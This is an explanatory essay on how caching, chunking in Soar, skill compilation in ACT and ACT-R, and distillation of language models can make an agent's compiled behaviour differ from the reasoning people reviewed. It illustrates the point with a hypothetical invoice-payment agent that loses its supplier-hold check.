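# How caching, chunking and distillation change what an agent does

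## How compiled behaviour can part from reviewed reasoning

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that takes in information about its situation and chooses what to do. Some agents work out each choice step by step, looking things up, comparing options and checking conditions before they act. This is slow and often repetitive, so designers have given agents ways to store the results of their reasoning and reuse them. Compilation is any learning process that replaces step-by-step reasoning with a faster stored form, such as a rule, a value in a table, a saved procedure or a change in the weights of a neural network (the numbers that determine what the network computes).

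People often decide whether to trust an agent by examining how it reasons. They read a reviewed procedure, which may be the agent's rules, the policy it is meant to follow, or the text a language model writes before its answer. Once the agent has compiled its reasoning into a stored form, it acts without running that procedure, and the stored form may give a different answer.

### Rules, policies and kinds of compilation

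Soar is a software framework for building agents, begun in the early 1980s. A production rule is an if-then rule that fires when its conditions match the agent's current memory. Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) gives the example of a robot with a rule that proposes moving forward when no obstacle blocks its path. When an object comes within range, the rule stops matching and the proposal disappears. Policy is a broader term for any mapping from situations to actions, including rules, tables and neural networks.

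When Soar's rules do not determine what to do next, the agent opens a substate, a scratch workspace where it reasons more slowly, for instance by imagining what each option would lead to. Chunking turns the reasoning behind a result into one new production rule, called a chunk, whose conditions are the facts outside the workspace that the result depended on. When those conditions are met again, the chunk supplies the result at once.

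In caching, the agent stores the result of a computation and looks it up instead of computing it again. Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, which may be another model, a search process or the same model given more reasoning or instructions. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the language model Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and student. They had it answer questions through slow multi-step prompting, discarded the intermediate text, and trained it to give the final answers directly. They compare this to a driver who plans the route to work on the first day and later drives it without thinking.

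Many language agents now use skills, which are saved procedures that an agent can retrieve for later tasks, and several systems from 2026 translate those skills into programs. *Program Distillation* (2026) aims to move a language model's abilities out of written reasoning and into what it calls System 0, a layer of reflexes on a "super-fast" timescale. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), Fan and Lan compared ten older architectures, including Soar, with 42 modern systems. They found that the modern systems had rebuilt many of the old mechanisms, often with no documented influence from them. None of the modern systems combined all the parts of Soar's version of compilation, in which a specific failure to decide opens an isolated workspace and the agent compiles whatever resolves the failure.

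### Why agents compile

The obvious reason to compile reasoning is speed. According to *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the Soar manual's chapter on chunking, a chunk can compress hundreds of rule firings into one. The added speed also makes the agent cheaper to run. When Yu and colleagues distilled a procedure for judging which of two chatbot answers was better, the output per judgement fell from about 2,118 tokens (word fragments) to 4.

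Agents also compile reasoning because the stored form can apply to new cases. Soar 9.4 learned 1,263 rules while doing arithmetic, each tied to particular digits. Version 9.6 learned only 8 rules in the same agent, because it replaced the digits with variables wherever the reasoning allowed. This is an improvement, but it also means that each rule applies to many sums on which nobody has observed it.

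*The Compilation of Decision Models* (Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz, 2013) works out when an agent should compile its decisions in advance rather than compute them as needed. It considers a diagnosis with one uncertain hypothesis (say, that a patient is having a heart attack), one possible action, and m yes-or-no pieces of evidence. Each piece of evidence has a weight, the logarithm of how much more likely that observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. An agent that computes adds up all m weights and acts if the total exceeds a threshold. An agent that compiles picks n of the m pieces, works out the right action for every combination of them in advance, and stores the answers in a table. The table has 2ⁿ entries, which is 1,024 for ten pieces of evidence and over a billion for thirty. The table will therefore usually leave out some evidence, and its recommendations will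 typically be worse than those of an agent that computes.

It can still be the better choice. Heckerman and colleagues score each design by its net value:

net value = r × (expected value of the decisions − cost of delay) − cost of memory

Here r converts the value of a single case into value over the system's lifetime. If delay is harmful enough, a quick table that ignores some evidence is better than a slow calculation that uses all of it. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) applies similar reasoning to "options", which are multi-step routines in reinforcement learning. The agent takes time to deliberate when choosing a routine, but while the routine runs, it relies on fast "but perhaps imperfect" knowledge compiled within its policy.

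A designer who fills in Heckerman and colleagues' table by hand knows exactly which evidence it leaves out, but when an agent compiles automatically from its own experience, the designer doesn't get a list of what was left out.

### What makes a compiled form correct

According to the Soar manual, a learned rule is correct if the agent would reach exactly the same result by reasoning through the same situation with the rule switched off.

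A compiled form is correct in this sense if it matches the agent's original reasoning, so it repeats any mistakes of fact or judgement in that reasoning. This is similar to fidelity in distillation, which measures how closely a student network's outputs match its teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right.

A rule is over-general if it can apply in situations where the original reasoning would not have led to the same result. Over-general rules are always incorrect, but other rules can be incorrect too. The Soar manual describes one such case, which it calls "disjunctive context conflation". Suppose two managers have approved a purchase. An agent checks that at least one manager has approved it, makes a single note of this, and places one order based on the note. A rule that links approvals directly to orders can match once for each manager and place two orders. This rule is not over-general,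 because it fires only where the reasoning would also have placed an order, but it is incorrect because it places two orders instead of one.

The standard only works for reasoning that comes out the same way each time. If the agent chose between options at random, no single rule can match what it "would have" done, and Soar does not add a chunk when it detects such a choice. Language models usually sample their words at random. For tasks with short answers, Yu and colleagues dealt with this by running the slow method several times on each question and keeping the majority answer. That is a reasonable fix, but the student then learns the teacher's most common answer, which may differ from the teacher's answer on a given run.

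### A payment agent

A compiled rule can match the reviewed procedure on every past case and still fail the standard. Suppose a company has an agent that pays invoices. Under the reviewed procedure, it pays if the invoice matches an order and a search finds no hold on the supplier. (A hold is an instruction not to pay, perhaps because of a dispute or suspected fraud.) The agent handles 1,000 invoices this way. All match an order, and none of the suppliers is on hold. The agent then compiles its experience into a shorter rule: pay if the invoice matches an order.

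In the next 1,000 cases, each with a different supplier and a matching invoice, 2% of the suppliers are on hold.

| Cases | Suppliers on hold | Reviewed procedure pays | Compiled rule pays | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Next 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 98% |

The compiled rule wrongly pays 20 suppliers, which are all the cases the hold check exists to catch. Because they make up only 2% of the total, the rule still agrees with the reviewed procedure 98% of the time, which would look like a good score on most dashboards.

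The first batch had no holds, so it must differ from the second in some way; maybe it came from long-standing suppliers. If 2% of suppliers had been on hold from the start, independently of one another, the chance of meeting none in 1,000 would be about one in 600 million. Rarer conditions can easily be absent from a batch by chance. If one supplier in 1,000 is on hold, a run of 1,000 cases will contain no holds about 37% of the time.

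### Three routes to a difference

The payment rule went wrong because a condition was missing from the compiled form. In Soar this can happen even if the agent ran the check every time. If the reasoning relied on something being absent from the scratch workspace, chunking has no general way to state when that thing would be absent, and by default it builds the rule without the test. "No hold found" is such a test if the agent keeps its search results in the workspace. Distillation can lose a condition more simply. Yu and colleagues kept only the questions and final answers, so a check that never changed an answer would leave no trace in their training data.

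Compiled behaviour can also diverge from reviewed reasoning when **it is applied to situations unlike those that produced it**. The payment agent's missing check, for example, did no harm until held suppliers turned up. In a neural network, there may be no single missing condition. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied training in which a model learns from a copy of itself that can see the correct solution. When a small reasoning model could see the solutions to a set of mathematics problems, its answers shrank from about 13,000 tokens to about 1,900. Words that express doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", fell from 182.5 per answer to 8.8.

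Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 of these solution-guided answers, all correct. Its score on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 54.79 to 20.21. Training it instead on 800 correct answers that it had written without help left it at 51.04. They think the model copied a confident style that only made sense with the solution in hand, and so lost the habit of questioning and correcting its reasoning on new problems. The comparison supports this explanation fairly well because both training sets contained only correct answers, although the answers in the two sets also differed greatly in length. But in chemistry, where the training and test problems were of the same kind, a related method made answers shorter and better.

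Finally, **the facts or instructions behind a compiled form can change without the form changing**. Suppose the payment agent did check for holds, but cached "no hold" for each supplier it had cleared. It would still pay a supplier that went on hold the next week. The Soar manual warns of the same problem. Facts recalled directly into the workspace do not become conditions of a chunk, so the chunk keeps firing even if the agent later revises those facts. For agents that learn from instruction, this is partly intended. If a rule fired only with the instruction in memory, the agent would have to fetch the instruction every time, and learning the rule would be pointless. But this also means that deleting the instruction does not delete the rule.

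*SkillSmith* (2026), a system that compiles agents' written skills, partly guards against this. It treats a compiled skill as valid only for the exact package of files that produced it, which it identifies by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. If somebody edits the instructions, the hash changes and the compiled skill is no longer valid. The guard covers only those files, so a new hold on a supplier would not invalidate the skill if the company keeps its list of holds in a separate database.

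### Why reviewing the reasoning misses it

An auditor reading the records of the first 1,000 payments would see a match, a search for holds, an empty result and a payment in each one. The auditor would be right to approve this reasoning as sound, but the agent no longer uses that procedure. "Pay if it matches" and "pay if it matches and there is no hold" give the same answer in all 1,000 cases, so the auditor can't determine which rule the agent learned by reading the records or comparing results.

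The auditor has to inspect the compiled form itself or test it on a supplier with a hold, because reading the same records more carefully would not help. Soar users can print any chunk and see that the hold condition is missing. A neural network has no equivalent line to read. Its training score may not help either. Kim and colleagues point out that the standard training objectives did not penalise the loss of expressed doubt in their models.

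### When the compiled form is better

Some differences between a distilled model and its teacher are improvements. Yu and colleagues gave their model a toy task, joining the last letters of given words. The slow method they used as teacher got 44.5% right on a test set of 200, and the student got 98.0%. The two therefore disagreed on at least 107 items, which makes the student badly incorrect by Soar's standard, even though it is far better at the task. Much of the gain came simply from training on examples, since the student still reached 87.5% without the majority-vote filter. On the judging task, the student agreed with human experts 58.4% of the time, against 49.1% for its teacher. But on grade-school mathematics, the model scored 52.77% when it reasoned step by step and 7.13% after distillation, about what it scored with no reasoning at all.

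Compilation can also bring an agent closer to the procedure people reviewed. A language model that reads a written skill on every run may skip steps or improvise. In *SIGIL*, Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026) translated 11 such skills into programs that enforce the prescribed steps and leave the remaining decisions to the model. They chose skills where getting the task right depends partly on following the procedure. Average adherence to the procedure was between 26.2% and 54.0% when the models worked from the text, and up to 100% with the compiled version. The compiler's own developers produced these results on a small suite, but the gap is very large. *HEXIS* (2026) compiles skills into state machines, which fix the order of the steps while a language model does the work within each one. The state machines outperformed a model working from the uncompiled skill in 15 of 16 settings,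 by 16.2 percentage points on average.

Both designs compile the order of the steps and leave judgement to the model. *Compile Away Uncertainty* (2026) divides the work one operation at a time, because turning a whole skill into a program may lose the flexibility that some decisions need. An operation becomes code only if the code passes validation on its own, and anything that depends on context stays with the language model. In the payment agent, matching an invoice to an order could become code, and so could the search for holds, provided the code runs a new search for every invoice.

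## Skill learning in the ACT theory, from 1981

An early and detailed account of compilation comes from psychology, where the agent is a person. ACT (Adaptive Control of Thought) is a theory of human thinking that researchers can run as a computer program and compare with people doing the same task. In the technical report *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1981), Anderson used ACT to explain how a skill changes over many hours of practice. Anderson (1982) published the theory in a journal under the same title.

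### Facts before rules

ACT separates declarative knowledge (facts) from procedural knowledge (production rules). Anderson claims that a beginner has only facts about a new skill. To act on them, the beginner relies on general rules learned earlier, such as rules for working through a list or for checking whether one statement follows from another. The beginner uses these rules to look up the facts and work out what to do, one small step at a time. Anderson calls this process interpretation.

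He studied three high-school students who had just read a textbook page on geometry proofs. The page listed the kinds of reason a proof may use, such as definitions and theorems, but gave no procedure for finding the right one. All three could still start, but two of them used a faulty method. They checked that a rule's conclusion matched the line they had to justify, but not that the rule's conditions held. This worked for the second line of the proof and failed on later ones. Like the payment agent, they had left out a condition that made no difference in the early cases, and they had done so before compiling anything.

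Anderson thinks it is safer to start with facts, because a fact affects behaviour only through other rules, which may reveal that it is wrong. A production rule controls behaviour directly and is much harder to correct. He imagines telling a gullible child, "If you want something, then you can assume it has happened." A child who stored this as a fact would soon find it false and ignore it, but one who stored it as a production rule would treat every goal as already achieved and never try to achieve anything.

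Interpretation is slow and fills up working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Anderson's students often lost an intermediate result and had to work it out again.

### Composition and proceduralization

Compilation in ACT has two parts. Composition merges rules that fire one after another into a single rule. Proceduralization writes a fact into a rule, so the person no longer has to retrieve it from memory. Anderson's example is dialling Mary's telephone number, 432-2815.

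| Stage | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule 1 | the goal is to dial a number, and X is its first digit | dial X |
| Original rule 2 | the goal is to dial a number, you have just dialled X, and Y comes after X | dial Y |
| After composition | the goal is to dial a number, X is its first digit, and Y comes after X | dial X, then Y |
| After proceduralization | the goal is to dial Mary's number | dial 4, then 3 |
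| After more of both | the goal is to dial Mary's number | dial 432-2815 |

Composition can quickly reduce the number of steps in a task. If a task takes N rules at first and each round of composition leaves a fraction a of them, it takes about N × aⁿ rules after n rounds. Merging rules in pairs makes a equal to one half, so sixteen rules become eight, then four, then two, then one. Working memory limits this process, because a merged rule can fire only if all its conditions fit in working memory at once. Proceduralization eases this limit by deleting the conditions that required a lookup.

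The last rule in the table can dial only Mary's number. If Mary changes her number, the rule will keep dialling the old one. Devaluation experiments test for this kind of persistence in animals. The original fact usually stays in memory alongside the rule. Anderson mentions reports of people who can dial a number but no longer recite it, and suggests that they forgot the fact because they had stopped using it.

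Composition can also merge unrelated steps. Suppose a child is adding a column of digits and hears the teacher's footsteps in the aisle. If ACT merged any two rules that fired in a row, it would learn a rule that adds digits only when there are footsteps. Anderson considers such rules harmless but useless, though they get in the way of useful ones. He therefore proposes merging two rules only when one sets a goal that the other carries out, even if an unrelated rule fires in between.

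### The loss of verbal mediation

Anderson illustrates compilation with one student who thought aloud while doing geometry exercises. The exercises followed a section on two postulates for proving that triangles are congruent (the same size and shape). One, called side-angle-side, requires two matching sides and a matching angle between them, and the other requires three matching sides. On the first problem that needed side-angle-side, the student reread the postulate, looked for each part in turn, and wondered aloud where the right angles fitted in. After four more problems, he reached another that needed it, said "Right off the top of my head I am going to take a guess," and named the postulate.

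Anderson takes three changes in the student as signs of compilation. The student was faster. He seemed to apply the postulate as a unit instead of matching it piece by piece. He had also stopped reciting it, a loss of verbal mediation that Anderson takes as evidence that the student no longer brought its wording into working memory. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) similarly describe how people who learn from worked examples stop mentioning the examples when they think aloud.

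This makes it hard to judge a person by their spoken reasoning, because the reasoning is easiest to hear when the person is about to stop using it. An examiner who approved the student's first explanation would have approved a procedure that he dropped within a few problems. Asking him to explain himself later might not help much. In *Production Compilation: A versatile cognitive mechanism*, Taatgen writes that people can consciously inspect facts but not production rules. On this view, a practised person can still give a good explanation from remembered facts, even if the rule that produced the action no longer uses them.

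We can't tell from the student's later remarks whether his new rule still checked both sides and the angle. He said, "There is only one of two," which suggests he may have been choosing between the two postulates the book had just taught. That shortcut would work well in those exercises but could fail in the next chapter. As with the payment agent, the better test is a problem where the shortcut would fail, such as one where neither postulate applies.

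One student is weak evidence for a general theory, so Anderson also applied ACT to published experiments. In one kind of experiment, people memorise a short list of letters and then say whether a new letter was on it. They take longer when the list is longer, but this effect shrinks if they practise with the same list for hundreds of trials. ACT explains this by proceduralization. With enough practice, people acquire rules such as "if the letter is A, say yes", which don't require them to keep the list in mind. The older rules remain, and whichever rule finishes first gives the answer.

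### Einstellung

Einstellung, a German word for a mental set, is the tendency to use a practised method where a simpler one would do. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with problems about measuring water. Suppose three jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. You can fill the largest jar, pour off 21 and then pour off 3 twice. After several problems with the same solution, people are given jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked to measure out 20. The practised method works again (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is easier to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. According to Anderson, people fixate on the practised sequence and miss the simpler subtraction, and about half a dozen trials can be enough to produce a strong effect.

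Luchins found the same thing in geometry. He gave people a series of problems where they had to prove two triangles congruent to show that two angles were equal. Then he gave them a problem with a much simpler proof, because the two angles were opposite each other where two straight lines crossed, and such angles are always equal. People who had done the series still used congruent triangles, while those who had not were much more likely to find the simple proof.

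ACT's explanation depends on how it chooses between matching rules. If one rule applies only in a subset of the situations where the other applies, ACT chooses the narrower one. At first, the rule for opposite angles is narrower, because it requires crossing lines, while the first rule of the triangle method requires only the goal of proving two angles equal. With practice, composition merges the steps of the triangle method into one rule that includes their conditions about triangles and matching sides. Neither rule is then narrower than the other, so the choice depends on strength, which grows with successful use. ACT can now choose the triangle rule because it has had more recent practice.

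The merged rule carries out the same steps as before and produces a valid proof, but merging changes which method the person chooses. A reviewer who checked only the new rule, or only the final proof's validity, would miss this change, and would have to look at how the new rule competes with the others. Anderson also considers a simpler explanation, that practice just strengthens individual rules. He rejects it because people come to prefer a whole sequence of steps, which composition would explain.

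Anderson generally thinks of this kind of learning as safe. ACT compiles only sequences that have worked, and he writes that the resulting rules don't really change behaviour except by altering which rule takes precedence. But he also describes a more worrying case, in which a procedure includes pulling a lever. Someone following it step by step can first consider whether pulling the lever would do any harm in the current situation. Once the procedure is fully compiled, pulling the lever is part of a fixed sequence, and many of these checks are gone. Anderson suggests that people compile gradually partly for this reason, since they may catch a missing check while they still monitor some of what they do. He cites the folk wisdom that most errors in learning skills such as flying come at the intermediate stage, but gives no data for it.

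### Production compilation

Anderson later abandoned this version of compilation. Taatgen and Lee write in *Production Compilation* (2003) that it lacked empirical support and had too many opportunities to learn faulty rules, some of which sent the model into endless loops or made it stop too early. Taatgen says in *Skill Acquisition* that he developed a replacement, production compilation, during a sabbatical in 1999. It became part of ACT-R, a later version of ACT.

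Production compilation does composition and proceduralization in one step. When two rules fire in a row, and the first retrieves a fact from memory that the second uses, the mechanism merges them and writes the fact into the new rule. Each rule can make at most one memory request, so the new rule can't become an enormous procedure. Taatgen and Lee give the example of adding three numbers. The older version of ACT and Soar's chunking could both learn a single rule that adds any three numbers in one step, which people can't do even after a lot of practice. Production compilation learns a much narrower rule, which gives the answer 6 when the goal is to add 1, 2 and 3.

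A new rule can be too general even though it is always more specific than the rules it came from, because those rules may express a very broad strategy, such as repeating whatever worked in a similar situation. Taatgen and Lee imagine an air traffic controller who once landed a DC-10 on the short runway. The controller could merge the strategy with this memory and learn the rule "if you have to land a DC-10, land it on the short runway." In the task they studied, this landing is allowed only in some weather and runway conditions.

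Taatgen and Lee attribute the error to the strategy of relying on old experience, not to a weakness in production compilation. This is only partly convincing. The original strategy searches memory each time for an experience similar to the current situation, so in bad weather it might find a better match, or none at all. The compiled rule skips that search, so it is over-general wherever a new search would have led to a different choice.

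### The air traffic model

Taatgen and Lee tested production compilation on a simplified air traffic control game, in which players bring planes from a queue into holding positions and land them before they run out of fuel. Their model started with the instructions stored as facts and general rules for following instructions. With practice, it learned rules specific to the game. One of them presses a key and moves the eyes to the wind display at the same time, without looking up an instruction in between.

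Taatgen and Lee compared the model with records of 65 students over ten trials of ten minutes each. The number of planes landed rose in much the same way for both (r² = 0.97, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship). The match was also close for the time needed to land a plane, but the model was much slower than people at moving planes between holding levels. It did better than people in the first few trials, probably because it started with the location of everything on the screen. They used ACT-R's standard settings throughout, so these results didn't come from tuning the model to the data.

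The model also changed its strategy, although nobody had programmed it to. At first it took one plane from the queue, landed it, and started again. Later it kept several planes waiting while giving priority to landings, as practised people do. The strategy changed because the model got faster. A runway had always been free by the time it brought in a plane, but now it brought planes in faster than it could land them. The instructions stayed the same, so a reviewer who read them, or watched only the early trials, might well not have expected the later behaviour.

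### How a rare error becomes a habit

Children often say "broke" correctly at first, then sometimes say "breaked" for a while, and later return to "broke". *Why do children say "breaked"?* explains this with a rule and a memory. The child adds "-ed" unless remembering the irregular form blocks the rule. Even adults may say "strived" because they rarely hear "strove". Taatgen and Anderson (2002), in *Why do children learn to say “Broke”?*, used production compilation to explain where the rule comes from.

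The model starts with three ways to form a past tense. It can retrieve the form from memory, leave the verb unchanged, or copy the pattern of another verb retrieved from memory. Copying is slow, so the model rarely does it. When it does, it usually retrieves an irregular verb, because irregular verbs are the most common, but occasionally it retrieves a regular example such as "work, worked" and copies the ending. Production compilation then merges the two copying rules into a single rule with "-ed" built in, which can be applied to any verb.

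The new rule doesn't take over immediately. ACT-R chooses between rules by estimating how useful each one is:

expected outcome = P × G − C + noise

P is the estimated chance that the rule will achieve the goal, G is the value of the goal, and C is the time required. The noise is random variation, which occasionally leads to a weaker rule being chosen. A newly compiled rule starts with a lower estimate than the rules it came from, but it gets extra noise at first so that the model will sometimes use it. In the simulation, the "-ed" rule appeared in the second month and overtook leaving the verb unchanged around the fourth. It never overtook memory, but it became the usual choice when memory failed. Another compiled rule, which left verbs unchanged, lost out to the alternatives and dropped out of use.

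This competition removes rules that are slow or often fail to give an answer. It doesn't directly remove rules that give wrong answers, because the model gets no feedback on its grammar. "Breaked" counts as a success because it is a past tense and was produced quickly. The original copying strategy could also produce "breaked", but only in the rare cases when copying was selected and the verb retrieved happened to be regular. Compilation made "breaked" quick to produce, so it became much more frequent. Taatgen and Anderson call the process "reasonably safe" because new rules are never completely different from existing ones, but they warn that behaviour can still change radically when a new rule performs much better than an old one.

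The model recovers as it receives more examples. It receives two correct past tenses for each one it produces, and it stores them all, including its own mistakes. The correct forms eventually become easier to retrieve, and "breaked" fades. When Taatgen and Anderson gave the model fewer examples, it made more of these errors. As in children, the errors were more common with rarer verbs, though the correlation was stronger in the model (−0.59, against −0.34 in children).

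When the model learned the "-ed" rule, it became much better at regular verbs, and its overall accuracy on irregular verbs hardly fell. But its errors on irregular verbs became easier to notice, which partly explains the apparent dip in performance. Before it learned the rule, when memory failed, it said "break", which listeners often don't recognise as a failed past tense. Afterwards it said "breaked", which is obviously wrong.

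### When compilation doesn't explain practice

Compilation doesn't explain everything people learn from practice. In one line of research, psychologists gave two groups different kinds of instructions for operating a simple device. At first, which group did better depended on the task, but the difference disappeared with practice. The researchers asked people to think aloud and modeled the strategies they used as beginners and after more experience. Compilation adequately explained the change in only one group. For the other, the researchers added a process in which people modify their procedures using what they know about how the device is set up. The facts from the instructions therefore seemed to keep shaping this group's procedures during practice, so changing those facts might also change the skill. But this evidence came from people thinking aloud, which becomes less informative as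 a skill is compiled.

The form of the instructions can also affect whether people carry out a check. Taatgen describes an experiment in which people learned to change a route on a simulated flight computer. They were supposed to check the new route on the map before finalizing the change. People who learned the procedure as a numbered list checked the map in 46% of trials, compared with 71% for people whose instructions also explained when each step applied. These figures don't show whether people who skipped the check forgot it, never properly learned it or compiled it away.

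## Chunking in Soar and the conditions it can lose, from 1984

Soar can record the reasoning behind each rule it learns, so a user can find the step where a check dropped out. Researchers couldn't do this with the people who skipped the map check at a flight computer. Steier, Laird and colleagues (1987) write in *Varieties of Learning in Soar* that chunking became part of Soar in early 1984. They soon adopted the hypothesis that chunking was sufficient for all learning. If that hypothesis is right, a Soar agent acquires every skill through chunking, and any kind of condition that chunking can't record could be lost from any of those skills.

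### How Soar makes a chunk

A Soar agent works by choosing operators, which are steps such as moving a tile in a puzzle or adding a part to a computer. Its rules propose operators and create preferences about them, for example that one operator is better than another. A fixed procedure uses these preferences to pick an operator. If they don't determine a choice, the agent reaches an impasse.

Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986), in *Soar*, describe four kinds of impasse. In a tie, several options remain and the agent has no basis for choosing among them. In a conflict, the preferences contradict each other. In a rejection, the preferences rule out every option. In a no-change impasse, the agent has no rule for what to do next, often because it has chosen an operator but has no rule for carrying it out.

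Each impasse opens a substate, where the agent can use all its usual methods and may reach further impasses. Most of what it writes there is scratch work that Soar later deletes. But sometimes a rule adds something to the outer state, such as a preference that breaks a tie. This addition is called a result, and Soar builds a chunk as soon as one appears.

Soar finds the chunk's conditions by back-tracing. It starts from the rule that produced the result and looks at each fact that rule tested. If the fact belongs to the outer state, it becomes a condition. If it was a scratch note, Soar finds the rule that wrote it and looks at what that rule tested, and so on until it reaches the outer state. Soar then replaces the labels of particular objects with variables, so that the chunk can match other objects that fit the same description.

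In the Eight Puzzle, eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three frame with one empty space, and the aim is to slide them into a given arrangement. Suppose three tiles could move into the space, and the agent has no rule for choosing between them. It opens a substate and simulates each move. A move scores 1 if it puts a tile in its goal position, −1 if it takes a tile out of its goal position, and 0 if it does neither.

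In Laird and colleagues' example, moving tile 6 down scores 1. The score depended on where the blank was, which tile was next to it, and where that tile belonged, so those facts became the chunk's conditions. No rule had tested the number on the tile, so the chunk doesn't include 6. It gives a score of 1 to any move that puts a tile in its place.

A chunk therefore contains the facts the agent's rules tested, which aren't always the facts that matter. If a designer stores the puzzle as a grid of numbers, the agent can't find the tile next to the blank without reading its number, so the number becomes a needless condition. With this grid, Laird and colleagues needed 112 rules to store a full set of solution sequences. They needed only 61 after they represented the tiles' relative positions directly and added a step-by-step test of progress toward the goal. The opposite problem, a chunk that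 omits a fact that matters, is more dangerous, and it happens when Soar has no record of a rule matching that fact.

Soar's designers also deliberately removed some conditions to make chunks faster to match. In *Chunking in Soar*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) describe deleting conditions that ruled out almost nothing. In one Eight Puzzle chunk, the deleted conditions implied that the blank was moving to the centre cell, the only cell with four neighbours. They accepted that these deletions slightly raised the chance of an over-general chunk, and reported that this had never caused a problem in practice.

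### The first demonstrations

*Towards Chunking as a General Learning Mechanism* (Laird et al., 1984) demonstrated chunking on the Eight Puzzle, tic-tac-toe and part of R1, a program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers.

In one Eight Puzzle problem, the agent examined 20 states when it wasn't learning. With chunking on, it examined 15, because chunks from the first few moves helped with later ones. When it solved the same problem again, it examined only the 10 states on its path to the solution. After practicing on a puzzle with different starting and final positions, it examined 16 states on the original problem instead of 20.

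Steier and colleagues add that chunks from these early puzzles and games carried over to symmetric board positions, although Soar had no explicit knowledge of symmetry. Back-tracing makes this possible because it leaves the board's orientation out of a chunk if the reasoning never used it.

The scoring method was an imperfect guide to solving the puzzle, and Laird and colleagues note that its imperfections carried over into the chunks. Such chunks are still correct in the manual's sense.

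R1 was a much larger test, with about 3,300 rules, and the Soar version eventually covered about a quarter of its functions. The next table shows how many decisions one small configuration task took with different numbers of handwritten rules for guiding the search.

| Hand-written search rules | Without learning | While learning | Repeat run after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 7 |
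| 2 | 243 | 111 | 7 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 7 |

With no hand-written search rules, the agent learned 59 chunks and needed 485 decisions on its first attempt. With two hand-written rules and no learning, it needed 243. Laird and colleagues explain that the agent learned so many rules because chunks were more specific than rules written by people. Their specificity didn't matter when the agent repeated the same task, and it needed only the 7 decisions the task required.

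They then gave a larger version 15 typical customer orders, and kept the chunks from each order for the next. During the first pass, learning reduced the number of decisions by 14% on average, mostly because the agent reused chunks within the same order. Chunks from earlier orders had only a small effect, which was sometimes harmful because some chunks were over-general and sent the agent down the wrong path. The agent recovered, but this took extra time.

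These chunks only guided a search, so the agent could discover that it had gone wrong and try something else. It would not have that chance if an over-general chunk made it pay an invoice. Soar could back out of a bad search but couldn't repair the chunk that had led it there, and Laird and colleagues list "recovering from overgeneralization" among the major abilities it still lacked.

### The payment agent in Soar

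Three Soar rules are enough to rebuild the payment agent and show how it loses its hold check. The outer state contains an invoice, the company's orders and a list of suppliers on hold. The agent has no rule that tells it directly what to do with the invoice, so it reaches an impasse and opens a substate, where these rules can fire:

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Match | the order number on the invoice belongs to one of the company's orders | note in the substate that the invoice matches |
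| Hold | the invoice's supplier is on the hold list | note in the substate that the invoice is on hold |
| Pay | the substate has a note that the invoice matches and no note that it is on hold | mark the invoice for payment in the outer state |

Suppose the supplier isn't on hold. Match fires and writes its note, Hold doesn't fire, and then Pay fires and marks the invoice. The invoice belongs to the outer state, so the mark is a result, and Soar builds a chunk.

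Back-tracing starts with Pay, which tested two things. One was the note that the invoice matches. Match wrote that note, so Soar goes back to Match and picks up its conditions, which are an invoice and an order with the same number. Pay also tested that there was no hold note. No rule had written one, so Soar has nothing to trace, and it leaves the test out. In slightly simplified Soar notation, the chunk is:

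```
(state <s> ^invoice <i> ^order <o>)
(<i> ^order-number <n>)
(<o> ^number <n>)
-->
(<i> ^decision pay)
```

A word after ^ names a property, and a letter in angle brackets is a variable. Because n appears twice, the two numbers must be the same, whatever they are. The chunk does not mention holds.

When an invoice arrives from a supplier on hold, the chunk marks it for payment immediately. The agent doesn't reach the impasse, so Hold never fires. All three original rules are still in the agent's memory, and an auditor who read only those would find the hold check in place.

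In an agent this small, a person could easily add the missing condition, because the hold note is absent exactly when the supplier isn't on the list. But many rules in a larger agent might write the same note, and some might depend on the absence of other notes, so chunking doesn't reconstruct the condition.

Soar can keep a test for absence if it concerns something in the outer state. *Chunking in Soar* already gives this rule in a footnote, so the gap is at least as old as that 1985 description. It also suggests a remedy. If the designer rewrites Pay so that it checks the hold list itself, instead of looking for a note in the substate, the chunk gains three conditions:

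```
(<s> ^hold-list <h>)
(<i> ^supplier <p>)
(<h> -^supplier <p>)
```

The minus sign means the hold list must not contain this supplier. The Soar manual also suggests attaching the hold note to the outer state, where Pay can test for it safely. Soar then has to learn more chunks, because writing the note becomes a separate result.

With chunking off, the two versions of Pay make the same decisions on every invoice. They differ only after the agent has learned from them. A reviewer who understands payments but not back-tracing would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

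A chunk can also lack a condition because it was built from another chunk that lacks it. Suppose the agent uses a substate two levels down to decide whether to pay, and the result belongs to the top level. Soar first builds a chunk for the inner substate, then traces back through that chunk to build another for the level above. The second trace can find only the conditions in the first chunk, which lacks the hold check, so the second chunk will lack it too.

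Turning chunking off, Soar's default, avoids these permanent rules, but Soar still builds temporary ones called justifications. It uses them to decide how long a result lasts, and it finds their conditions by much the same analysis as for chunks. According to the manual, justifications can be over-general too. They can do less damage because they apply only to the particular objects that produced them, and Soar deletes them when their conditions stop matching.

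### Other sources of incorrect chunks

A chunk can omit conditions that influenced a decision through preferences between operators. Suppose the payment agent can either pay an invoice or refer it to a manager, and a rule creates a preference for paying if the supplier is long-standing. The agent pays a long-standing supplier, and Soar builds a chunk. By default, back-tracing follows the rules that proposed and carried out the payment but not the rule that created the preference, so the chunk will make the agent pay new suppliers too.

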